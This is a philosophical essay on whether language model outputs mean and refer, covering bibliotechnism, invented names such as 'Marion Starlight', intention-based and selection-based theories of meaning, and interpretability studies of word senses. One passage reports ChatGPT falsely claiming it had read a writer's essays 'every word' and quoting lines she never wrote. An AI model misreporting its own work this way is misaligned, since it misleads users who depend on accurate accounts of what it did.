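If a model's words get their reference from the writing it was trained on, it is natural to compare the model with a library. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology" that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have already worked out. The writer Ted Chiang compared prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what follows them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald turned the comparison into a definite claim, which they named bibliotechnism, from the Greek for "book" and "skill". It holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald defended this view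 against an obvious objection, then raised a harder one.

### Copies and originals

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. So does the same word in a printed copy of her book, although nobody was thinking about Shakespeare when the press printed it. Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's word has basic meaning and the printed one has derivative meaning. Only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with basic meaning. Other words have derivative meaning if a suitable causal chain leads from them back to words with basic meaning.

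This differs from the distinction between original and derived intentionality. A friend's handwritten birthday note has only derived intentionality, but its meaning is basic in this sense because she wrote it herself.

A copied name keeps its reference even if nobody supervises the copying. If a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to him. A model that repeats a passage from its training text is therefore no harder to explain than a photocopier. But most of what chatbots produce is new. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains why this makes the question of reference different for a model than for a book. A reader can interpret both in the same way, but the book had an author, while the model produces new sentences without being an author.

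### From copied words to new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald approach new sentences through n-gram models, which are much simpler than modern language models. An n-gram model chooses each word by looking only at the n − 1 words before it, and picks among the words that followed them in the training text according to how often each one did. Suppose the whole training text were:

- Shakespeare wrote plays.
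- Plato wrote dialogues.
- Shakespeare was born in 1564.

With n = 1, the model draws at random from the eleven words without using context, so it mostly produces strings like "in wrote Shakespeare". The chance that three draws give "Shakespeare wrote plays" is 2/11 × 2/11 × 1/11, or about 1 in 333. With n = 2, the model uses the previous word. After "wrote" it picks "plays" or "dialogues" with equal probability, so it sometimes produces "Shakespeare wrote dialogues", which is not in the text. With n = 3, the previous two words always determine the next one, so the model can only copy the original sentences. With real training text, n would have to be much larger, such as 1,000, before the model could only copy.

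Lederman and Mahowald treat the model that only copies as a photocopier. They also think that each word from the n = 1 model keeps its meaning, because they picture the model as choosing an occurrence of a word in the training text and copying it. But if those words form a sentence by chance, they judge the sentence as a whole to be meaningless, like sand that the wind has blown into the shape of writing. The words have lost the "glue" that held them together in the original.

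They find the n = 2 model a less clear case but lean towards the same verdict. The model may produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", but its choice of "plays" depends only on "wrote", not on "Shakespeare".

Some very simple programs do reliably preserve the structure that joins the parts of a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one that finds the names in a sentence and replaces each with another name chosen at random from its training text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might return "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this thought, and the name came from a different place than the rest of the sentence. But the sentence is false, because Plato was born nearly two thousand years earlier, and that is a good reason to think it is about Plato.

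A language model would have to preserve more than grammar, because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Their example is "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." They propose a property called intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it according to the conventions of English. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible even though it is false.

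Intelligibility is not enough for meaning, since wind could blow an intelligible sentence into the sand. The process that produces the sentence must also depend causally on whether the text it started from was intelligible. As a rough test, Lederman and Mahowald suggest asking what the process would produce if its input were different. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, but the wind would leave the same marks whatever people had written.

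A new sentence from a language model can therefore inherit its meaning in two ways. Its words get their meanings from earlier occurrences, and the way they fit together comes from the model's sensitivity to the training text as a whole. This explains the difference between chatbot output and the poem left by waves without assuming that the chatbot has thoughts. "Glue" is still a metaphor, and judgments about the simplest models rest on intuition, but the argument depends less on those judgments because a modern model's output depends on far more than one preceding word.

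### Marion Starlight

This account works for new combinations of old words, but it is harder to apply to a new name, which has no earlier occurrences to inherit meaning from. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. They told it not to reveal who the person was, because they would try to guess.

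ChatGPT came up with the name "Marion Starlight" for someone born in the eighteenth century. According to its reply, Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, played a critical part in the Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald assume, for the example, that nobody in the training text had called him that.

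In their other task, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name parts of it and describe the picture using those names. In this task, even the things named did not exist until the model drew them. They gave no result, saying only that the task seemed "solidly within their capabilities", since other researchers had found that models could draw and manipulate pictures by writing code. One reply about Robespierre demonstrates the ability but doesn't measure how reliable it is. Still, there is little reason to doubt the ability now, since a coding assistant does something similar whenever it writes a new function, names it and uses the name elsewhere in the program.

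*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested how models that process both images and text use made-up names that the experimenters had taught them. The models used these names most often for new objects and least often for familiar ones, where GPT-4o Mini preferred the ordinary word especially strongly. Human learners are similarly reluctant to give a second name to something that already has one. A bibliotechnist can explain these results fairly easily, because the experimenters supplied the names and decided what they stood for, which nobody did for "Marion Starlight".

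### Whose intention could the name depend on?

If bibliotechnism is true and "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, the reference must come from people. Lederman and Mahowald look in four places for a human intention that could explain it.

The people who rate a model's replies during training might give its words meaning. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that such feedback is what connects a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald doubt this, because models produce apparently meaningful text before they receive any feedback. They expect that models at that stage could also invent names well enough.

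The developers' intentions might also give a model's words meaning. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and the reading still refers to it because the makers intended every number on the display to stand for a temperature. Developers might have a similarly general intention about a model's words. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if the same output were meaningful only in the chatbot.

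*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* still bases derivative reference on design intention. It denies that a chatbot's names are linked to human chains of communication, but holds that the chatbot's output can still have meaning and be true or false. A defender of this approach could accept the result about the two teams. If an artist built a device exactly like the thermometer as an ornament, with no thought of temperature, one could reasonably say that its numbers did not report a temperature.

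The user might also supply the intention, by wanting whatever name comes back to refer to the person described. Lederman and Mahowald challenge this by imagining a model that receives random strings of words as prompts. One string happens to match their request, and the model replies as ChatGPT did. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. By their own standard, the random prompt was not a meaningful request, so their conclusion is plausible only because the rest of the reply describes him.

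They consider the reader the most promising candidate. Cappelen and Dever had proposed interpreting a system's words in whatever way would give the interpreter the most knowledge. This proposal rules out writing by the wind, which is too random to give anyone knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". People could learn from the croak that rain was coming, yet the frog would not have produced an English word.

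A bibliotechnist could instead say that new names refer to nothing while the rest of a model's text is still meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald mention this option, but it means denying that some text has the meaning it seems to have.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect this idea with interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many circumstances and is easy to use. An interpretationist may think that models already meet this standard, which would explain their new names. The conclusion is conditional, and does not imply that models are conscious or intelligent. In the preprint, Lederman and Mahowald go a little further, saying that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism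 should count the new names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires or intentions.

### An altered English

Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute the theory's account of ordinary sentences. They agree that photocopies are usually meaningful, but argue that this is only because copying preserves the meaning of an original. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means something because Carson meant something by her words and the machine changed little. A handwritten copy with so many errors that it no longer made sense would not preserve her meaning. And if an ant's trail happened to look like a sentence, a photograph of it would mean no more than the trail does.

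People wrote most of the text that language models are trained on, so it is more like *Silent Spring* than like the ant's trail. Some of it now comes from other models, a case that Lederman and Mahowald set aside. They could treat that text as a copy of a copy, but for Hattiangadi and Schoubye it would be another photograph of the ant's trail.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use the test for causal sensitivity to argue against the people who proposed it. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its members had written the training text, with all the same statistical patterns, a model would plausibly learn exactly the same weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) and give the same replies. They conclude that language models are sensitive to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility and not to intelligibility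 itself.

They are right that training responds only to patterns in the text, but a photocopier would fail this test too. It would print the same marks from a page of English and a page of English* that looked exactly alike. The copies would still mean different things because the originals did. On an externalist view, the outputs of models trained on books from Earth and from Twin Earth would differ in meaning for the same reason. Lederman and Mahowald had already noted that a photocopier responds to ink, and that this doesn't matter as long as it reliably turns words into words.

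The altered English also changes what the training text means, but its writers still understood it, so the test gives no reason to expect a model trained on it to produce gibberish. Such different meanings would probably change some of the text's statistics too. People write "coffee" near "cup" and "hot" because of what coffee is like, and a community that used "coffee" for shoes would write it near other words.

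If a model were trained on Baggio and Murphy's ant trails, its training data would have the patterns of text without the meaning. But bibliotechnists, who compare language models with libraries and photocopiers, can agree with externalists that this model's words would mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider what it takes to understand a string of words. If a reader only has to be able to assign it a meaning, they argue, then any string can be understood by the conventions of some possible language. A chatbot's output would then have only "ersatz" meaning, which readers attribute to it by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If understanding instead requires the reader and the producer to arrive at the same interpretation, nobody can understand a chatbot, because it has no interpretation of its output.

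The published definition avoids the less demanding version, since it specifies English and does not treat intelligibility as sufficient for meaning. The demanding version fits a photocopied *Silent Spring*, because a reader can reach the same interpretation as Carson even though the photocopier has none. "Plato was born in 1564" is a harder case, since nobody meant that sentence when the program produced it. Bibliotechnists think that inherited words and structure are enough for meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that somebody has to have meant the sentence. The altered English does not settle which of them is right.

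### Barras and the frog

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbot sentences have their ordinary meanings, but they don't think "Marion Starlight" needs a special explanation. They ask us to imagine a friend who plays the same game and describes Marion Starlight in much the same words, but who was thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, and misremembered the facts. They think the text is still about Robespierre.

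They treat the drawing in the same way. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but had meant to give the names the other way round. Ted is still the rooster. If the friend's intention makes no difference, there is no need to ask what GPT-4 intended. They describe Lederman and Mahowald as concluding that GPT-4 must have intended to refer to Robespierre, which is stronger than the 2024 paper's conditional claim. But the objection does not depend on that description because, if correct, it removes the problem that intentions were supposed to solve.

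The drawing example is convincing because "rooster" and "croaker" have settled meanings in English and the picture contains only one of each. The Barras example is less clear. If the friend revealed the answer, a player who had guessed Robespierre might reasonably complain that the clues about Barras were false, rather than that the friend had been talking about Robespierre all along.

ChatGPT's clues do not fit any one man perfectly either. They include a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, the commoners of France, but the best-known one was by the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The name would still refer to Robespierre if it belongs to whoever fits the clues best, but it might refer to nobody if the fit must be perfect.

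Further questions could show whether anything besides the clues ties the name to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that attributing an intention to the model helps to predict its answers. Suppose someone asked where Marion Starlight came from and the model said Arras, Robespierre's home town, which it had not mentioned before. It might have worked this out from the clues alone, as a human player could. If it kept giving facts about Robespierre even when the clues pointed to somebody else, that would be better evidence of an internal state linking the name to him, though not necessarily of an intention.

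Stone and Stojnić see no need to call a model's meanings derivative of ours, but their argument gives bibliotechnists an explanation they had lacked of how a model's new name can refer to someone. The clues consist of old words, such as "pamphlet" and "monarchy", whose meanings the model inherited. If the clues determine who Marion Starlight is, the new name inherits its reference through them, and nobody has to have intended it. This works only for names that come with enough description. On this account, if ChatGPT had replied only "I am thinking of Marion Starlight", the name would have referred to nobody, whereas a friend who said the same thing might already have had Robespierre in mind.

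## 2025 and 2026: do words need a speaker's intention to have a meaning?

The argument about photocopies raises the more general question of whether a sentence means anything if nobody meant it. In September 2025 Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that intentions determine what words mean, that language models lack the right intentions, and that everything a chatbot produces is therefore literally meaningless. In June 2026 Stone and Stojnić defended the opposite view, that words keep their ordinary meanings whatever their producer intends, even when the producer is a person.

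### Bats, pronouns and tall children

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with a woman called Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She could be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Linguists treat "bat" as two separate words that look and sound alike, known as homonyms. To find out which word Sita used, we naturally ask what she intended to say.

The case is most persuasive in the version where everybody misunderstands Sita. She mistakes a cricket bat in the window for an animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If her audience's interpretation determined what she said, it would be true.

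They allow an exception. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence, cannot tell which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What she has reported then depends on the first speaker's intention, which she doesn't know. They think this is rare in conversation. But a chatbot that passes on what people have written is in a rather similar position, except that Sita defers to the speaker and, in their view, a chatbot cannot.

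Sentence structure can be ambiguous too. In "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", the briefcase may be Frank's weapon or the boy's luggage. Pronouns can also be ambiguous. After reading "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most people will picture Maya in glasses. If they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far, they will picture Sita in them. With a little more background, they could picture Maya wearing Sita's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a chatbot with no intentions produced these sentences, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses.

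Their last case of this kind is "Malik is quite tall". Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, and they put the average for boys his age at 102 to 109 centimetres. He is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so whether the sentence is true depends on the comparison the speaker intends. They add that a chatbot's sentence might get its comparison from the user's message. This is a large concession, because chatbots mostly answer questions. If Malik's father asks whether his son is tall for his age and the chatbot replies "Malik is quite tall", the comparison comes from the father's question.

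### From ambiguous words to all words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a general argument against the view that a chatbot's unambiguous words have a meaning. Marks and sounds have meanings only by convention, and conventions are arbitrary, like the custom of eating with chopsticks. "Awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings over time, and the same marks would mean something else in infinitely many possible languages. So something has to determine which conventions apply when a person uses a word, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is the speaker's intention. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she is talking about a car if she is speaking British English, and about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English.

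They do not think a speaker can make a word mean whatever she likes. Sita cannot use "boot" to mean part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her. She needs beliefs about what her words mean and how people will take them, as well as an intention to say something.

As with Lucy and Peano, Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean implicit beliefs and intentions, which show in what a person does, so they ask less of speakers than it may seem. Sita's implicit beliefs about "bat" consist in her having two concepts, one for each of the two words. Her implicit intention consists in one of these concepts, rather than the other, leading her to speak.

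The general argument shows that something must connect a word with one set of conventions rather than another, but not that the connection must be in the mind of whoever produces the word. Suppose a driver in Leeds asks a chatbot where his spare wheel is and it answers, "Look under the floor of the boot." His question is in British English, and the model learned this use of "boot" from British writers. Those facts connect the word with cars rather than footwear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need to explain why such connections are not enough, and why a model cannot have the implicit attitudes that would be enough.

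### Tokens, training and the F train

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base part of their case against implicit attitudes in models on how developers split text into tokens. In byte pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together. Trained on English, it will probably produce "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". The method is designed for efficiency, so many tokens do not match words or their meaningful parts. They conclude that information about which units have meanings is lost before the model begins to process the text.

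Stone and Stojnić point out that people have a similar problem with speech. Speakers do not leave gaps between words, so listeners have to infer where each word begins and ends. "I wanna racket", for example, sounds the same as "I wanna rack it", which a pool player might say before setting up the balls. In experiments published in 1996, the psychologist Jenny Saffran and two colleagues found that eight-month-old infants can use statistical patterns in speech to pick out words. Stone and Stojnić say that language models use similar evidence to resolve such ambiguities. A sequence of tokens also spells out the original text exactly, so anything a reader could learn from the letters is still there for a model to learn.

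Hattiangadi and Schoubye also appeal to training. They argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and its only implicit intention is to predict the next one. They contrast the model with Sita, a person asked for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near the university, and recommends it because she wants to answer truthfully. A model computes probabilities and picks a token partly at random. Sita can also word her answer in several ways, but they all recommend the same train, whereas a model that answers the same question twice may contradict itself.

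Stone and Stojnić do not need to settle whether a system trained in this way could still have intentions of its own, because they agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that there are strong reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. The two pairs disagree about what this implies for the meaning of chatbots' words.

### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who thinks chatbot text is meaningless has to explain why it seems meaningful and how people learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced it. If Sita came across an ant's trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read it as about an animal or sports equipment, depending on which came to mind. She would still agree, if asked, that the trail itself meant nothing.

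It can be useful to pretend that a chatbot's words have meaning. Suppose you ask one whether any mammals can fly, and it answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. But if you take it to refer to the animal, the reply is relevant and you learn something true, whereas if you take it to refer to sports equipment, the reply is obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye relied on this pretence themselves, because they got the average height of five-year-old boys in their example about Malik from ChatGPT, and according to their theory the text that gave them the figure was not about boys or centimetres.

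Mallory, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, had proposed a similar account in 2023. Mallory holds that chatbot text is literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", and that people who use chatbots are playing a game of make-believe whose point is to learn about the world. The philosopher Kendall Walton's standard example of such a game is saying that a town is on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker treats Italy as a boot only because that is a good way to tell people where the town is.

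*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares the sceptics' view of chatbot text with the way the American statesman Daniel Webster saw the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation in New Hampshire that resembled a face. Webster treated it as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity. But pretence does not explain why people often learn something about the world from a chatbot's answer, when they would learn nothing about it by reading a message into a cliff. The difference must come from the model's training, which made its output depend on what people had written about subjects such as bats, trains and the heights of children.

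A sceptic can accept this and treat the model as an instrument. Tree rings carry information about past weather, though they are not statements about it. Mallory's chapter in *Communicating with AI* (Oxford, 2026) is titled "Large Language Models are Stochastic Measuring Devices". But to get information from a chatbot's answer, a reader has to take "bat", "mammal" and "fly" in their English senses and combine them according to English rules, which nobody does with tree rings. Hardly any other way of reading the answer would work. If those rules do not apply to the text, it is hard to see why using them works so well.

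### Three propositions that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić describe the whole dispute as a choice among three propositions, each of which has something in its favour:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It could be meaningful only if chatbots had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

The claims that chatbot output is meaningful, that meaningful output requires intentions, and that chatbots lack intentions cannot all be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful, as do Bender and her co-authors in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Cappelen and Dever, in their 2025 book manuscript *Going Whole Hog*, deny that chatbots lack intentions, and describe ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires intentions. Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with photocopiers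 also allows words to have a meaning when their immediate source intends nothing, but Stone and Stojnić do not treat the meaning of a chatbot's words as second-hand. They think that philosophers have been wrong about human speech, and that a correct theory of it applies unchanged to chatbots.

To support the claim that the output is meaningful, they cite Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT about her essays. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it answered that it was, "every word", and mentioned lines about Madonna and Instagram that she had not written. Her complaint that the quotations were not in her essay makes sense only if the chatbot's text said that they were. Developers who say that they want honest chatbots also assume that the output has meaning, since only something that can be true or false can be honest in their sense. So do AI researchers when they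 use the word "hallucination" for invented facts and sources. If a made-up citation is a failure, other citations must succeed in referring to real publications.

A sceptic can restate all of this without saying that the text has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and Bender and her co-authors would say that readers took the text to contain quotations. Stone and Stojnić find such phrases cumbersome, but they could still be correct. A stronger objection is that the sceptic has to explain what makes one interpretation the most natural. If it is the rules of English and the rest of the conversation, the sceptic has described sentence meaning without calling it that. If it is whatever comes to the reader's mind, then Guinzburg was only reporting what the text made her think of, and someone who thought of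 something else would have no reason to agree that the quotations were false.

Stone and Stojnić consider meaning "a low bar", and think that saying a chatbot's sentence has a meaning is not praise. They also doubt that the intention theory would help anyone improve a chatbot. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them". If only a speaker's intention could give "them" a reference, a developer might make chatbots avoid pronouns and repeat the whole phrase instead, which would make the sentence longer but just as misleading.

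### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić think the process by which a speaker selects a word, not her intention, determines which word she has used. They rely on psychologists' models of how people produce speech.

In these models, speech starts with an idea that the speaker wants to put into words. A concept in that idea, such as the concept of a dog, activates an entry in her mental vocabulary, and the activation spreads to related entries such as "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry is selected and triggers further steps that supply the word's grammatical form, its sounds, and finally the movements of the mouth. The process is fast and unconscious, and it can go wrong at different points. If the wrong entry is selected, the speaker says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". If the right words are selected but their sounds swap, "big feet" comes out as "fig beet".

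Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae* but says, "Rats belong to the family felidae." She has said something false and will lose the point, even if everyone can tell that it was a slip. She did not intend to use the word "rats", yet she used it, and it did not mean cats just because she was thinking of cats. Stone and Stojnić conclude that intending to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it. Using it depends on which entry the speaker selected, and whether that entry goes back through other speakers to whoever introduced the word.

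This also explains why Sita's remark about the bat was false. She selected the word for the animal, so she used that word, whatever the people around her thought. The two theories agree about her because she selected the word she intended. They disagree only when a speaker's intention and selection differ, as in the quiz, where the verdict favours Stone and Stojnić.

The slip disproves the claim that each word needs its own intention, but it is a weaker objection to the view that a speaker needs only a general intention to speak English. The contestant was trying to say something and knew what "rats" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that her standing beliefs about the word gave it its meaning, even though she did not intend to use it. A chatbot would still have no such beliefs.

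Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, uses other cases to argue that an intention is necessary, in reply to Green's argument that sensitivity to grammar is enough to make a chatbot's output consist of words. An English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not said "go", and Koch says this is because she did not intend to. In an example from Searle, Italian troops in the Second World War capture an American soldier, who recites the one line of German poetry he remembers, without knowing what it means, hoping to pass for a German. Koch says that he has spoken German only if he intended the sounds to be a German sentence.

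Stone and Stojnić can explain both cases without intentions. The cough did not come from the speaker's vocabulary, and the soldier's line goes back to people who spoke German. Sleep talking would be a better test, because the words come from the speaker's vocabulary although she is presumably not trying to tell anybody anything. A bilingual woman's husband may report that she spoke French in her sleep and said something about a rabbit on the roof. It would be odd to correct him by saying that she only made noises that resembled French. A sceptic could reply that a sleeping speaker still has the concepts that go with the words. That would make meaning depend on what is going on inside the speaker when the words come out, rather than on what she intends, which is close to what Stone and Stojnić say.

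### The doctor's mistakes

In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, Dr X wants a nurse to give medication at six o'clock to Mary, the patient in Room 9. The doctor looks at a watch, points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instruction, although the doctor had a different patient and a different time in mind.

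Dr X then sends the nurse a text meant for a child at school: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić grant that the nurse was wrong about what the doctor meant, but think it would be bizarre to say that the nurse only imagined that the message had a meaning.

The stopped-watch example is the better of the two because "in two hours" runs from when the doctor speaks, whatever the watch shows. With the text message, someone could say that "the test" referred to the school test all along and that the nurse misunderstood it. Both examples show that what an instruction means can differ from what its author had in mind, and that people hold one another to what it means. They don't show that a message can have a meaning when nobody intended anything by it, since Dr X intended something both times.

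### Pronouns and the rules of conversation

Pronouns are a harder test for Stone and Stojnić, because most philosophers think the speaker's intention determines whom "she" refers to, and almost every paragraph a chatbot writes contains pronouns. Stone and Stojnić argue that the rules of the language determine the reference. In their theory, the people and things under discussion are ranked by prominence, and each new sentence changes the ranking according to fixed rules. A pronoun refers to the most prominent one that fits it, so "she" refers to the most prominent female.

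The order depends partly on how the sentences are connected. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" makes sense because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach" instead, readers look for an explanation and can't find one. The connection can also change who a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz is reacting to what Phil did, but Stanley if the sentence is comparing what Phil and Liz each did, because "him" and "Stanley" are in the same grammatical position.

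A theory based on intentions can explain these examples too, since a speaker who is making a comparison will presumably intend "him" to refer to Stanley. So Stone and Stojnić turn to a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People feel that the speaker has used "her" for Reagan by mistake, although Thatcher is a woman, has just been mentioned and would make sense here. According to Stone and Stojnić, the feeling persists even if the speaker explains at once that she meant Thatcher. If "her" referred to the person the speaker obviously had in mind, the sentence ought to sound fine.

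The sentence sounds fine if the speaker stresses "her". Stone and Stojnić reply that stress is part of the language and changes how the two halves of the sentence are connected. The example is good evidence that grammar limits what a speaker can make a pronoun refer to, but it does not show that grammar always leaves only one possibility.

The red glasses example raises a difficulty for Stone and Stojnić. "She" is Sita if the remark about glasses explains how Sita managed to see so far, and Maya if it describes the person Sita saw. Stone and Stojnić can say that there are two structures, each with a definite meaning. But something must then determine which structure a speaker has produced, just as something must determine which of the two words "bat" the speaker has used. For people, Stone and Stojnić can point to the process that produced the sentence. For a chatbot, the answer depends on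 whether anything inside it distinguishes the two structures, which is an empirical question.

### Does a model tell the two kinds of bat apart?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model's internal states do not settle what its output means, at least for single words. They write that the vector for "bat", the list of numbers a model uses to represent that token, is the same whether the word refers to an animal or sports equipment, so no internal state involving it could settle which one the model's output is about. Stone and Stojnić, however, say that training makes a model develop different vectors for different senses.

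Both descriptions are true, but of different vectors. Every "bat" starts with the same fixed vector, as every "Muhammad" does. The network then adjusts it in a series of stages called layers, where a mechanism called attention adds information from other words in the text. After the first layer, the vector for "bat" depends on the words around it. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves out the starting point, called *layer 0*, when comparing word meanings inside models, because the vectors there do not yet reflect the context.

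A much simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, one for a word's links with animals and one for its links with sport:

- "bat" starts as (1, 1), because it has both.
- "owl" is (2, 0).
- "umpire" is (0, 2).

Suppose also that attention adds half the vector of the most relevant earlier word. In "The owl chased the bat", the vector for "bat" becomes (1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (2, 1). In "The umpire held the bat", it becomes (1, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (1, 2). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, and a large model has dozens of layers, but context changes a word's starting vector in the same way.

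Researchers have looked for this in actual models. Stone and Stojnić cite two studies, from 2019 and 2021, of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. More recently, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) examined three models that write text. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) lists them as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In all three, the vectors for the two senses of an ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. They moved back together by the last layers, yet the models still predicted different words depending on the sense.

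The researchers also intervened in the models by copying internal states from one run into another and by disabling layers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of vectors alone, because it tests whether the differences affect what the model does. Because of the convergence in the last layers, anyone who looked only there might conclude that a model treats both senses alike. Comparing vectors can also mislead because, as *From Associations to Activations* notes, a model's vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, so two of them can look similar for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

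So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong that a model has only one representation for both kinds of bat. When a model writes "bat" after a question about flying mammals, its internal state reflects that context. But these experiments measured how models process an ambiguous word that is already in the text, and Stone and Stojnić's theory is about what happens when a speaker chooses one. The difference is small, because a chatbot processes each word it has written before it chooses the next.

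In one case, the sceptics may be right even by Stone and Stojnić's standards. These models draw only on earlier words, so if one of them began a text with "A bat" and nothing before it favoured either sense, its vector for "bat" might favour neither. Sita, by contrast, knows what she has seen before she speaks. The model might settle on a sense only when it went on to write about wings or wickets. If it stopped after "A bat is stuck in the window", there might be no fact about which word it had used.

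### Whether history is enough

The evidence about vectors removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments, but not their argument that any set of vectors, like any set of marks, could have infinitely many interpretations. A model may keep two groups of "bat" vectors apart without either group being about mammals.

Their own account of people makes this harder to defend than it looks. They explain implicit beliefs about words as a system of internal units that correspond to the words and whose properties vary systematically with the words' meanings. A model with distinct states for the two senses of "bat", each with its own effects on what comes next, has at least part of such a system. They would answer that the model's states track which tokens occur together, not what the words stand for. To reply to that, Stone and Stojnić need to appeal to the history of the words, which links one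 sense of "bat" to animals through generations of speakers.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history is not enough to explain what it refers to. He is replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, who used Putnam's Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O, to explain that our word "water" refers to H₂O because its history involves H₂O. Ostertag agrees that this explains why the word does not refer to XYZ, which we have never come across. But wherever the history of "water" involves H₂O, it also involves oxygen, so it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen.

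He borrows the underlying principle from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. If John develops paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and his friends José and Maryan do not, it helps to mention that only John had untreated syphilis, but not to mention something all three had in common.

Ostertag considers whether we might defer to chemists, who would never call pure oxygen "water", but chemists vary their use of the word too. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept something that she would reject for an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ostertag concludes that a word's history is only part of what gives it a reference. He stays neutral on whether Kripke was right to require each new speaker to intend to use a name as others do. He accepts that a model's words would refer if models could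 have such intentions or if the requirement were mistaken, but he has doubts about both.

His objection is a good one against the view that causal links alone connected "water" to H₂O. It is less relevant to what happens once that connection exists. People had settled that "water" refers to the liquid, and not to one of its elements, long before anyone trained a language model, and their intentions may well have helped settle it. The remaining question is whether a word keeps its reference when it passes to a system that has no intentions. On Kripke's view, the receiver must intend to preserve the reference. Stone and Stojnić say the receiver need only take in the word and later select it.

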